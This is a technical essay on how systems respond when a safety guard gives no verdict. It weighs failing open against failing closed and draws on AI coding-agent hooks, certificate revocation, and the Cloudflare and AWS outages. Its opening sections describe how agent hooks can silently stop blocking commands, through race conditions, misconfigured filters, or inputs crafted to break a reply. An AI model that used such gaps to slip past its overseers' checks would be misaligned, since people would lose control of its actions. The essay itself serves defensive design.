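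Code that rejects invalid JSON can still miss an empty reply, because a hook with no objection may also return nothing. In July 2026, a user reported in *Race condition silently disables hooks that exit quickly* that Cursor sometimes stopped reading before a fast hook's reply had fully arrived, so it received a partial or empty "deny" and ran the command. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and advised users not to rely on a hook alone to stop risky commands.

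### Counting only explicit approval

Strict parsing treats a reply as approval only if it says so in exactly the expected form. Everything else is either a denial or no verdict:

```
decision = "no verdict"
reply = ask_guard(command, deadline = 2 seconds)

if is_valid(reply) and reply.command_id == command.id:
    decision = reply.verdict

if decision == "approve":
    run(command)
else:
    block(command)
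```

The program initially treats each command as unapproved, and only a valid reply from the guard can change that. The identity check prevents a late approval for one command from releasing another. The comparison must match the whole word, because a search for "safe" anywhere in the reply would also match "unsafe". This design follows Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing access by default.

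If the host system needs an approval before it can act, strict parsing also covers a guard that never ran, because the missing approval blocks the action. The hooks in these coding agents work mostly as vetoes, so an action can continue if no hook blocks it. A small configuration mistake can therefore remove the veto without causing any failure when the check is due. In Claude Code, for example, a hook with the filter `mcp__memory` appears to cover every tool from the "memory" server but matches none, because the filter lacks `.*` at the end. Copilot logs and skips a malformed hook entry, then loads the rest of the file.

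Failing closed also blocks actions when a hook's output is irregular but harmless. Some hooks returned `null`, JSON's value for "nothing", when they had no objection, and Cursor used to accept this. Around version 3.4.17, built in May 2026, Cursor began treating `null` as invalid and blocking the action. The user who reported the change in *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed* marked Cursor as "unusable". Staff agreed that it was a bug and said that `null` should count as empty output. As a workaround, they suggested returning an empty JSON object, `{}`, which Cursor treats as no objection. Fully strict parsing would reject `{}` too, so every existing hook that signals no objection by returning no explicit decision would have to change.

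Even rare formatting errors add up over a long task. Suppose 0.5% of a guard's replies are unreadable and an agent runs 200 commands. The chance that at least one command gets blocked for this reason is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the errors are random, retrying each unreadable reply once reduces the chance to about 0.5%. Retrying doesn't help if the command makes the reply unreadable, as in the Cursor bug, because the second reply will be unreadable too.

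Some model providers can force a model's output to follow a fixed format, which prevents most invalid JSON. But the format needs to include an option for "cannot decide". If it allows only "approve" and "deny", a model that can't read an image still has to output one of them, and the host system can't distinguish that answer from a real verdict.

A host system can also be strict about approvals and lenient about denials. Claude Code does this in part. A hook that exits with code 2 blocks a command even if the hook's JSON output is broken or contains "allow". Claude Code can also reject a hook's approval if the hook left a background process running that might still be writing to the same output. This makes sense when a mistaken block wastes a few seconds but a mistaken approval could let a command delete someone's files.

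## How can the cost of proceeding be weighed against the cost of stopping?

When a guard gives no verdict, a designer can compare the average cost of letting such cases through with the average cost of blocking them. This takes three estimates: *q*, the chance that an unchecked case is harmful; *H*, the cost of letting a harmful case through; and *B*, the cost of blocking a harmless one.

Proceeding does damage only if the case is harmful, so it costs *qH* on average. Blocking does damage only if the case is harmless, so it costs *(1 − q)B*. Proceeding is therefore cheaper when

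*qH* < *(1 − q)B*, or equivalently *q* < *B/(B + H)*.

Suppose a fraudulent payment costs a business $500, and turning away an honest customer costs $5 in lost profit and goodwill. Declining a payment is cheaper on average when the chance of fraud is above 5/505, or about 1%. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, approving a payment unchecked costs 50 cents on average and declining it costs almost $5, so the business should approve. If 5% are fraudulent, approving costs $25 and declining costs $4.75, so it should decline, even though 95% of the customers it turns away are honest. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about large card payments, which a bank can rationally refuse even when they are probably legitimate.

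The threshold also depends on the size of the payment. In Elkan's example, a bank earns 2% of each legitimate payment and loses the full amount of each fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. *B* and *H* are then the differences between approving and refusing:

| Payment | *B* | *H* | Threshold |
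|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20.40 | $40 | 34% |
| $500 | $30 | $520 | 5.5% |
| $5,000 | $120 | $5,020 | 2.3% |

A single setting for all payments is therefore a crude policy. A size limit like Slash's comes much closer to the cheapest choice.

Both costs need the same baseline. A business that counts a missed $500 fraud as a $500 loss and a blocked one as a $500 gain has counted the same money twice. Elkan recommends measuring all costs and benefits from the position before the decision, which makes this mistake easier to avoid.

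### When the failure is itself a clue

The company's fraud records understate *q* because they cover only payments that a working guard approved. If the guard normally stops 90% of fraud, and 0.1% of approved payments turn out to be fraudulent, then about 1% of all payments are fraudulent before the guard acts. In the example above, using 1% instead of 0.1% moves the business from a clear case for approving payments to the break-even point.

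The guard may also be more likely to fail on a harmful case than on a harmless one. Bayes' rule accounts for this by multiplying the prior odds of harm by the ratio of the failure rate on harmful cases to the rate on harmless ones. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, the prior odds of fraud are 1 to 999. If the guard is fifty times more likely to fail on a fraudulent payment than on a legitimate one, the odds after a failure are 50 to 999, or a 4.8% chance of fraud. A ratio of ten is enough to reach the threshold.

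Such a factor can arise without anyone intending it, because unusual inputs are both harder to process and more suspicious. An attacker can also trigger the failure deliberately, as with the Cursor bug, which an extra quotation mark could set off. tianpan.co's *Build vs Buy for Guardrails* argues that guards tend to fail during traffic anomalies that often accompany abuse. The post gives no data for this, but a *q* measured in a quiet month is clearly a poor estimate of *q* during an attack.

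The policy can change *q*. If criminals learn that a payment system fails open, they have a reason to cause outages, and more of the unchecked payments will be theirs.

If a fallback model still produces a probability, the same kind of correction applies. Elkan derives a formula for adjusting a probability when the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, changes. If fraud rises from 0.1% to 1% of payments, a payment the fallback rated at 0.2% should count as about 2%, which is over the threshold. The formula assumes that the new frauds look like the old ones, but an opponent has a strong incentive to make them look different.

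### The browser that asked for permission

Web browsers had this problem for years. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority, which can revoke the certificate if someone steals the site's private key. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser checked with the authority while connecting to see whether the site's certificate had been revoked. If no answer came, a browser that "hard-failed" rejected the certificate and one that "soft-failed" accepted it.

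In his ImperialViolet blog post *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, explained why browsers soft-failed. Connections to the authorities sometimes failed without any attack. Hotel Wi-Fi, for example, often blocked them until the guest had logged in, even though the login page itself needed a certificate. And if every browser hard-failed, attackers could take down large numbers of websites by flooding one authority's servers.

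An attacker generally needs to intercept a victim's traffic to use a revoked certificate, and someone who can do that can usually block the OCSP check too. *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (Langley, 2012) compares soft-fail, where the browser accepts a certificate if the check gets no response, to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash".

Applying the cost rule alone would not have revealed this problem. Suppose one connection in a million is such an attack, and the check fails in every attack and in 1% of ordinary connections. A failed check then makes an attack a hundred times more likely, but still only one failed check in 10,000 comes from an attack. Unless an attack does about 10,000 times as much harm as a blocked page, soft-fail remains the better response under the rule, and it stops none of the attacks. The rule determines the response to a missing verdict, but it doesn't establish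 that the guard is worth having.

GRC, a security software company, disagreed with Langley. Its *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* reported running Firefox with hard-fail since the option first appeared and never having a problem. That is good evidence that hard-fail can work for one careful user, but it doesn't answer the objection about flooding, because an authority's servers become a tempting target only when millions of browsers depend on them. According to Langley's reply on ImperialViolet (2014), GRC also argued that a browser could download a list of revoked certificates at a safe moment and use it during a later attack. This can work only if the browser fetched the right list after the revocation and before the attack.

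Langley himself made an exception for signed programs. An attacker who emails someone a malicious program may not control that person's network, so the revocation check will often get through. Failing open is much less harmful when the people the guard is meant to stop can't make it fail.

Browsers eventually replaced live revocation checks with lists sent to users in advance. Chrome began sending a list of important revocations, which an attacker could block only by cutting off updates continuously from the moment of revocation. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes a more complete list, which Firefox stores locally and updates every 12 hours. Mozilla turned it on for desktop users in version 137, and Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025) reports that it reached Android in version 145. Firefox's list covers all known revocations, compared with about 1% for Chrome's, and requires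 about 300 kB of downloads a day.

A local list of revoked certificates also makes strict checking easier, because the browser can check it without contacting a server. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* states the aim of hard-failing "to the greatest extent possible". The drawback is that a list can be half a day old, so the browser may rely on outdated revocation data for a short time, though it doesn't skip the check as a fail-open system would.

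Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, switched off its OCSP service in August 2025, after handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, attributed the decision mainly to privacy, because each request revealed to the authority which site someone was visiting, and also to the effort of running the service. Soft-fail was not the stated reason. Let's Encrypt is also moving to certificates that last 45 days (de Wet, *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP*). A stolen certificate that expires sooner does less damage if nobody revokes it, so the shorter lifetime reduces *H* without any check.

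### Hours lost to a required guard

If a product needs two independent services and each works 99.9% of the time, both work 99.8% of the time. Each service is down for about 8.8 hours a year, and together they stop the product for about 17.5 hours. Amazon Web Services' *Availability* calls a service a hard dependency if its failure stops the product, and a soft dependency if the product can compensate for the failure.

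A guard that fails closed is a hard dependency. AWS gives 99.95% availability as a common goal for online shops, which allows 4 hours and 22 minutes of interruptions a year. A guard with 99.9% availability would by itself cause twice that much interruption. *The Calculus of Service Availability*, which describes practice at Google, recommends that each critical dependency have one more nine of availability than the product, so a product that aims for 99.99% needs dependencies at 99.999%. It lists failing open as one remedy for a dependency that falls short.

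AI services often fall short of full availability. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected figures from OpenAI's and Anthropic's status pages for the 90 days to early September 2026. OpenAI's APIs, the interfaces through which other programs call its models, were available 99.94% of the time, which amounts to about 1.3 hours of downtime. Anthropic's Claude API was available 99.5% of the time, or about 10.8 hours of downtime. Claude's availability had been lower in the spring, at around 99.05% over 90 days, according to Uptime Institute (2026).

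Multiplying availabilities assumes that services fail independently. If a chatbot and its content filter use the same provider, they may go down together, and the filter's outage then matters little because there are no answers to filter. But a backup from another provider may help less than the calculation predicts. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within hours of each other on 3 September 2026, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a cause. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* warns that such calculations give only a rough order of magnitude.

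Availability figures can also make failing open look free, because it adds no downtime. Suppose a shop handles 1,000 payments an hour and its fraud model is down for 8.8 hours a year. At *q* = 0.1%, failing open costs about $4,400 a year and failing closed about $44,000. At *q* = 5%, failing open costs about $219,000 and failing closed about $42,000.

### The deadline is part of the policy

A guard that is running normally can still miss its deadline. If a request passes through five checks in sequence, and each independently times out 1% of the time, the chance that at least one times out is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. On a service with a million requests a day, about 49,000 would take the failure path even without an outage.

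AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* suggests choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and then setting the deadline so that 99.9% of calls finish in time. With five checks, that reduces the share of requests on the failure path to 0.5%. For a guard, the false-timeout rate also determines how many requests go unchecked or are blocked needlessly, so the people responsible for safety should probably help choose it.

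The cost rule limits how long waiting is worthwhile. At *q* = 0.1%, approving a payment unchecked costs 50 cents on average, so even a perfect verdict can't save more than that. If keeping the customer waiting another second costs more than 50 cents, the system should stop waiting. The possible saving is greatest at the 1% threshold, where approving and declining both cost $4.95. The choice between failing open and failing closed also matters least there, so money is better spent on getting a verdict than on making that choice.

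Running independent checks at the same time gives each one longer to answer. If five checks have half a second in total, each gets a tenth of a second when they run in sequence, but can have the full half second when they run in parallel. This matters because, according to a guide to guardrail latency on tianpan.co, a small classifier takes 10 to 50 milliseconds, while a large language model acting as a judge can take 7 to 10 seconds.

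Retries also reduce timeouts, but they can prolong an outage caused by overload. AWS describes a chain of five services that each try three times, which can multiply the load on the last one by 243. Short deadlines can cause problems too. One Amazon system's limit of about 20 milliseconds was almost always long enough, except just after new servers started, when opening a secure connection took longer. A fail-open guard with the same fault would let a few requests through unchecked after every software release.

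### Refunds, other defences and long outages

*H* is lower when a mistake can be undone. Suppose the shop rechecks each payment the next morning, before the parcel ships, and catches 90% of frauds at a cost of $10 each. *H* falls from $500 to $59, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 8%. At *q* = 5%, approving is now the cheaper choice.

People can disagree about what counts as reversible. *Build vs Buy for Guardrails* suggests that a filter that removes personal data from a model's output can probably fail open, since missing some for ten minutes is "annoying but recoverable". The latency guide on the same blog points out that personal data can't be taken back once it is on a user's screen, which seems the better argument. The first post is more convincing when it recommends failing closed for tools that can send emails or issue refunds. Blocking is usually easier to undo, because someone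 can release a held email later but can't recall a sent one. But some blocks can't be undone either, such as refusing a ticket for a train that then departs.

Other safeguards also lower *H*, as long as they are still working. If a spending limit reduces the average loss from $500 to $50, the threshold rises to 9%. But a second filter on the same failed server shouldn't count. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, recommends keeping safety-critical protection on the machine itself so that it remains available when remote services fail.

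The better choice can change as an outage continues. Suppose *q* starts at 0.1% and doubles every ten minutes as word spreads among fraudsters. It reaches the 1% threshold after about 33 minutes, and the shop should decline from then on. *B* can also rise, because customers can retry after a brief failure but may be unable to buy food if their cards fail all day. If *B* reaches $50, the threshold rises to 9%, so the shop should keep approving for longer. Designers need to estimate whether *q* or *B* will grow faster, and the system needs to start a timer at the first failure.

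*The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), a proposed design for supervising AI agents, bases its response to a timeout on the risk of the action. If its safety model misses a deadline, high-risk actions fail closed and create a priority case for auditors, while lower-risk ones may proceed with mandatory logging and escalation. Repeated timeouts put the whole deployment into a degraded mode. The researchers built a prototype to demonstrate the architecture but did not test whether these rules reduce harm in a particular field.

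### Chow's reject option

In 1970, the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer costs 0, a wrong one costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*. The classifier should reject whenever its most likely answer has more than a *c* chance of being wrong. With two classes and a probability *p* that the case is positive, this gives three ranges:

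- above 1 − *c*, answer "positive"
- from *c* to 1 − *c*, reject
- below *c*, answer "negative"

With *c* = 0.2, the classifier answers only if its estimated probability of being correct is above 80%. If *c* is 0.5 or more, rejecting never lowers the expected cost, because a random guess between two classes has an expected cost of 0.5.

The cost rule for payments is the same calculation with unequal costs and no third choice. If the shop can also send a payment to a human reviewer for $2, and the reviewer is always right, approving is cheapest when *q* is below 0.4%, declining is cheapest when it is above 60%, and review is cheapest in between. At *q* = 5%, review costs $2, compared with $4.75 for declining and $25 for approving. If review cost more than $4.95, either approving or declining would always be cheaper.

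Chow's rule applies to a model that is working but unsure, while a crashed model gives no probability. A host system that treats both as "no verdict" loses useful information. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes cases that a model rejects because they are ambiguous from those it rejects because they are unlike its training data, which can be a sign of a broken sensor or a deliberately misleading input. Such cases may well have a higher *q* than payments that arrived during a power cut. A sensible policy could let payments through after a random timeout and hold those that the model rejected.

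Rejecting more doubtful cases also reduces availability, by an amount that depends on the model. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested gates that let a model's decision take effect only if it met a safety target. A gate on an AI agent's calls to outside tools remained fully available at a target of 0.70 but nearly closed at 0.90. A stronger model that moderated comments could still handle most cases at 0.90. The experiments used one fixed model for each task, so they provide little evidence about how other models would perform.

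### Where the calculation breaks down

Chow's rule is optimal only if the model's probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. Hendrickx and colleagues instead favour setting the thresholds from the classifier's measured rates of true and false positives. That works for a model with plenty of test data, but not for a crashed guard, which produces no output to measure.

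The business needs to know only whether *q* is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about Chow's rule. If the rule requires 80% confidence, it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. Similarly, the payment shop can approve without knowing whether *q* is 0.01% or 0.1%.

When the plausible values of *q* lie on both sides of the threshold, the shop should use their average, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an outage is an ordinary fault, with *q* = 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is an attack, with *q* = 20%. The average is about 2.1%, so the shop should decline, even though the outage is probably an ordinary fault. Outages are rare and attacks rarer, so the weights are hard to estimate and may be little better than guesses.

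Even measured rates may not carry over to new conditions. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated monitors that watch for failures in AI-controlled robots. Researchers had set one monitor to raise false alarms 5% of the time on validation data, but it raised them 26.5% of the time in the evaluation.

*H* is also an average, and the mistakes it covers can differ greatly in seriousness. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) gives the example of a car that misreads road signs. Reading a speed limit of 30 as 20 is much less serious than reading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30. If the host system can distinguish such cases without the guard, it can use a different threshold for each.

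The calculation helps little when *H* is catastrophic. With *B* = $5 and *H* = $1 billion, the threshold is five in a billion. Counting past cases can't distinguish a chance of one in a billion from one in a hundred million, yet the first favours proceeding and the second favours stopping. Averages also mislead a company that a single loss would bankrupt, because it wouldn't survive to benefit from the cases that go well. In such cases it makes more sense to rule out certain outcomes first and then use the cost rule to choose among the remaining options.

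Whoever sets the policy may not pay for both kinds of mistake. If a shop pays only $50 of each $500 fraud and someone else covers the rest, its own threshold for failing closed rises from 1% to 9%. At *q* = 5%, the shop would save money by failing open, but failing closed would reduce the total loss. Similarly, browser makers would have chosen hard-fail for certificate checks, but the certificate authorities would have paid to defend their servers against the resulting attacks.

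Adding everyone's costs together corrects the shop's incentive but doesn't make the outcome fair. Elkan notes that costs can include lost time or illness as well as money, and people may reasonably disagree about how to put a dollar value on time or illness. Using a $5 average for each declined payment also treats a customer who can use another card the same as one who has no other way to pay for medicine.

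## What can a system do other than proceed unchecked or stop?

A host system that gets no usable answer can often keep working by reusing the last good data, applying a simple rule, putting cases on hold, allowing fewer actions, calling another model, or handing control to a simpler controller. An outage at Cloudflare in November 2025 involved several of these fallbacks, mostly by accident.

### One bad file at Cloudflare

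Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors and filter out harmful traffic. Cloudflare's Bot Management product includes a machine-learning model that scores every request, giving probable bots low scores. Website owners write rules that use the score, for example to block all requests below a certain value.

The model depends on a "feature file", a list of the traits it checks in each request. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to its whole network almost at once so that the model could keep up with new bots. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traced the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change gave the query access to a second set of tables. Because the query didn't specify which set to use, it returned duplicates, and the number of rows more than doubled. The file normally listed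 about 60 features, but it now exceeded the 200-feature limit of the software that read it.

Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, the program that passes requests on to websites. The new version had no code to handle the error, so it crashed and visitors saw an error page. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Sites that didn't use the score noticed nothing, while sites with rules against bots blocked real people. Other products failed in other directions:

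| Part of the system | What went wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New proxy | Crashed on the file | Visitors got error pages |
| Old proxy | Scored all traffic zero | Rules against bots blocked people |
| Access, which controls logins to companies' applications | Most new logins failed | Failed logins stayed blocked, but existing sessions continued |
| Email Security | Lost a source of data on internet addresses | Mail still arrived, with weaker spam detection |

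At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so each five-minute run could produce a good or bad file, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Cloudflare's status page coincidentally went down too, and engineers suspected an attack. At 13:05 they moved Access and a data-storage service to the older proxy, which reduced the damage. At 14:30 they sent out an earlier copy of the file, and most traffic recovered. By this timeline the main outage lasted about three hours, although Cloudflare later put it at two hours and ten minutes.

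Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings during the outage because the login page used another Cloudflare product that had failed. Some redirected their visitors around Cloudflare. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) found that these changes began at about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. The social network X became reachable again this way, but the network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. In effect, these companies failed open manually, since their sites ran without Cloudflare's bot checks. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for such companies to consider, including who had approved the emergency changes and what the planned fallback would be next time.

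### The order Cloudflare chose

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes changes the company completed by May 2026. When a system can't read a new configuration, it now keeps using the last one that worked, where possible. If that isn't possible, it fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than no service for that product. Cloudflare chose to have the bot classifier fail open, so traffic would continue without the usual scoring. Cloudflare also releases new configurations in stages, so a bad file should affect only a small share of traffic before the system detects it and restores the old one.

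Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) calls the choice between failing open and closed a trade-off between security and reliability. Cloudflare's new default favours reliability. That probably suits a news site, which loses more from three hours offline than from three hours of extra bots, but it may not suit a bank that uses bot scores to stop criminals from trying stolen passwords. In its report on the December outage, Cloudflare (2025) said that some services would probably let the customer choose.

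### How old is too old?

Old data is worth using as long as it works better than the next option. Suppose a bot classifier catches 90% of bots when first deployed and loses two percentage points an hour as the bots change, while a simple rule catches 60%. The classifier is the better choice for 15 hours. If the only alternative is to let everything through, it stays better for 45 hours, provided it doesn't start blocking more real visitors.

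A system can't always reuse its model's previous answer. The last fraud score was for someone else's payment, so a payment system can return to an older version of its model but not to that score. A cooling plant can keep its last setpoint because the new decision concerns the same plant.

Many systems limit the age of data by giving it an expiry date. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes how the company sends login credentials to its servers in advance and makes them valid for many hours, so a short failure of the delivery system does no harm. If the failure outlasts the credentials, their expiry can cause problems. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how, that October, credentials expired in Redshift, a data-analysis service, and automated software tried to replace the affected servers. AWS couldn't launch new ones, so the replacements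 stalled and some customers' databases stopped answering queries.

The same outage began when a program that updates network addresses overwrote a newer plan with an old one. The program had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but it was then delayed, and another program installed a newer plan in the meantime. A clean-up process later deleted the old plan, and with it every address for DynamoDB, a database service on which many others depended. A system that fails stale should therefore check the age of its data at the moment of use, and protect the copy it relies on from routine deletion.

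Failing stale also requires the host system to detect that the new data is bad. A feature file with 190 wrong entries would have passed Cloudflare's size limit. Rolling out new files in stages can catch such an error if its effects show up quickly.

### Rules, queues and narrower permissions

A simple rule needs no model and can run on the same machine as the host system, but it usually catches less than the model does, and attackers can learn to avoid it. Cloudflare's December 2025 plan was to let traffic through with "a passable classification" if the bot module failed. Choosing that classification is hard because website owners set their own thresholds. A score of zero would label everyone a bot, the highest score would label everyone a person, and a middle score would pass on some sites and fail on others. A separate label for "no score", like Stripe's "unknown", would let each owner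 decide how to treat that traffic.

Holding cases for later creates a backlog. If cases arrive at rate *a* and an outage lasts for time *D*, *aD* cases are waiting when it ends. If the guard can process cases at rate *c*, clearing the backlog takes *aD/(c − a)*, because new cases keep arriving. For example, if 100 payments arrive each minute and the guard can process 120, a one-hour outage leaves 6,000 payments waiting, which take five hours to clear.

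Retries raise the arrival rate, and if *a* exceeds *c* the backlog never clears. Brooker (2022) argues in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that retries mostly make things worse in real systems. At Cloudflare, for example, waiting logins and repeated attempts overwhelmed the customer dashboard after engineers restored the feature file, and the dashboard didn't recover until about 15:30.

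AWS had a worse case in October 2025. One of its systems had to renew connections to a very large number of physical servers after the database came back. The work took so long that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. The system made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of its machines, and it finished about three hours after the original fault ended. A host system that holds cases should limit the size of its queue and drop cases that no longer matter, such as a payment the customer has already made with another card.

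A system can also continue with fewer permissions, allowing only actions that don't need a new check. In Cloudflare Access, for example, existing sessions continued while new logins failed. An AI agent whose guard has failed might still be able to read files but not delete them or send email. Someone has to decide in advance which actions to allow, and an action that looks harmless may not be, such as reading a file that contains passwords. An existing session may also belong to an intruder.

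Restrictions can also lock out the people who would fix the problem. In both of Cloudflare's outages that autumn, security controls kept engineers from using tools they needed. Cloudflare has since set up backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026.

### Calling a second model

A second model helps only if it keeps working when the first one fails. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies, but ThousandEyes observed that the Cloudflare outage affected services from both. Switching from one to the other would have been little help to a user who reached both through Cloudflare.

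The replacement must also be able to do the job in the required format. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested several language models as supervisors of a simulated chemical plant. Two of them couldn't follow the required reply format in any of their trial runs, 20 for one model and 10 for the other. Testing a backup model before relying on it would reveal this kind of failure.

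Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses among the three wrong options. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Pairing the two best models may therefore give less protection than expected, even if they come from different suppliers.

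Those percentages can't serve as the beta factor for a guard, because when a guard can only approve or decline, two wrong models always give the same wrong answer. A designer needs to know how often the second model is wrong *when the first is wrong*. Suppose each model misses 5% of fraud. If their errors are independent, 0.25% of fraud gets past both. If the second model misses half of what the first misses, 2.5% gets past both, ten times as much.

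*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to the approve-or-decline case, since it uses 568 forecasting questions with yes-or-no outcomes. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But this measure probably overstates how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. If each model gave a 50% chance of heads for every toss of a fair coin, their errors would be perfectly correlated even though none of them had made a mistake.

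How much shared errors matter depends on why the host system needs the backup model. If the main model's server has crashed, the backup only has to be accurate enough on its own. If the main model refused to answer or couldn't interpret an image, the backup may well do the same. Checking the backup's answers against the main model's is also a poor way to test it. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake.

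### A simple controller in reserve

In machinery, a simpler controller can sometimes take over from a complex one. In 1998, Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues described a design called Simplex, as a way to upgrade control systems safely while they run. The complex controller normally runs the machine, but engineers don't have to trust it, because a monitor switches to a simple, verified controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple one couldn't recover. Designs of this kind are known more broadly as runtime assurance.

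The monitor has to switch to the simple controller early enough for it to keep the system within its limit. Suppose an AI controller can raise the level in a tank by at most 2 cm a minute, and the simple controller needs five minutes to stop the rise. The monitor must then switch at least 10 cm below the limit, or 12 cm if it checks only once a minute. A larger margin is safer but causes more unnecessary takeovers.

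Unlike most failure policies, Simplex also protects against wrong answers that arrive on time, because its monitor checks the state of the plant and doesn't need an error message. But it requires a reliable model of the plant and a simple controller that can keep the plant safe. Nobody has a small, verified program that can read a chest scan or judge whether a message is a threat, so Simplex has nothing that can take over from AI models that do these tasks, although a person sometimes can.

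Rosenthal tested a related arrangement on a simulated distillation column, which separates a mixture of two liquids by boiling. Every five minutes, a language model proposed purity targets for the top and bottom of the column. Ordinary controllers adjusted the flows to meet the targets, so the model never operated equipment directly.

If the connection to the model failed or timed out, the AI supervisor stopped without retrying or switching to a backup model. The ordinary controllers don't need the model, so in a real plant they could continue with the last targets. The design allowed for this, but Rosenthal's simulation didn't test it because the simulation ended when the supervisor stopped. The strict rule also served the research by ensuring that every result came from the model named in the records.

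Other runs do show the column working without the AI's influence. Before a proposal took effect, a rule-based gate simulated the next 30 minutes and checked nine safety limits. If the proposal broke one, the gate blocked it and kept the last accepted target. In three of five scenarios at the normal operating point, the gate blocked 11 of the 12 proposals in every run and kept the plant's original targets. The column stayed at least as close to those targets as it did with an unchecked AI. In one scenario, the accumulated error was 0.061 with the gate and 0.198 without it.

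Losing this AI would do little harm while the column is holding steady, because a conventional controller with fixed targets handled disturbances about ten times better than the unchecked AI. The AI was nearly three times better at bringing the column to its targets from an unusual starting point, so an outage would matter more then. These figures come from one simulated column and one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

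Keeping the last accepted target did not undo drift that the gate had already let through. At one operating point, the unchecked AI mistook a disturbance for a new goal in six of ten runs and moved its targets step by step in the wrong direction. The gate still passed the early steps, because each looked safe for the next 30 minutes. It eventually stopped the drift and cut the worst error from about 11.5 to 0.8, but by then the last accepted target had already moved, and the column didn't return to its original targets within the hour. In a separate test without the gate, adding one sentence to the model's instructions prevented the drift in all ten runs.

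The other weakness appeared at the start of a run, when there was no earlier target to keep. The plant's normal purity target lay exactly on a safety limit, and at one operating point the controllers slightly overshot it. In all 50 runs at that operating point, the gate rejected the first proposal and the run ended. Rosenthal suggests setting the target slightly inside the limit. A fail-stale system also needs a safe starting value that engineers have checked in advance.

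### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Around 2001, Amazon's website began to show delivery times next to its products. Each web server got them from a cache, a local store of recent answers, because the main database couldn't handle so many requests. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every server then queried the database, which locked up and brought down the whole website. Amazon's warehouses around the world also stopped, because they used the same database.

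Gabrielson (2019), an engineer at AWS, uses this case to argue that fallbacks often make outages worse. Fallbacks run rarely, so their bugs stay hidden, and they start when other things are already going wrong, which is hard to reproduce in a test. He also questions why a company would rely on a fallback in an emergency if it isn't good enough to use all the time.

His earlier essay, *Modes Considered Harmful* (2006), treats the number of operating modes as one of the most important measures of a system's complexity. Ten components, each with a normal mode and a fallback, can combine in 1,024 ways, and engineers will have seen few of these in operation.

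Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 supports the argument. Engineers turned off an internal testing tool with a switch that Cloudflare had used safely in earlier incidents, but never on that type of rule. This exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic had errors for 25 minutes.

Gabrielson recommends making the main system more reliable, sending data in advance, or letting the calling program handle the error. If a system must have a second method, he would run both continuously and use answers from each, so that both are tested regularly. That costs more, and it works badly when the second method is much less accurate. A payment company wouldn't want a crude rule to decide half its payments just to test it, but it could run the rule on every payment and only record the result.

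Accuracy also partly answers his question about why anyone would keep a worse method in reserve. A rule that stops 60% of fraud is worse than a model that stops 90%, but it is better than no check during the nine hours a year when the model is down. The benefit still has to outweigh the risk of making the outage worse. Suppose a fallback saves $10,000 in a typical outage but has a probability *x* of causing a larger failure that costs $200,000. It is worth having only if *(1 − x)* × 10,000 is greater than *x* × 200,000, which means *x* must be below about 4.8%. Amazon's database fallback clearly failed that test, but a local rule that puts no load on other systems may well pass it.

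The argument that fallbacks are untested is weaker against failing stale, which means falling back to older data. Cloudflare ended its November outage by restoring a feature file that its network had already used in normal operation. The code that switches back to an old file may still be untested, but operators can exercise it on purpose.

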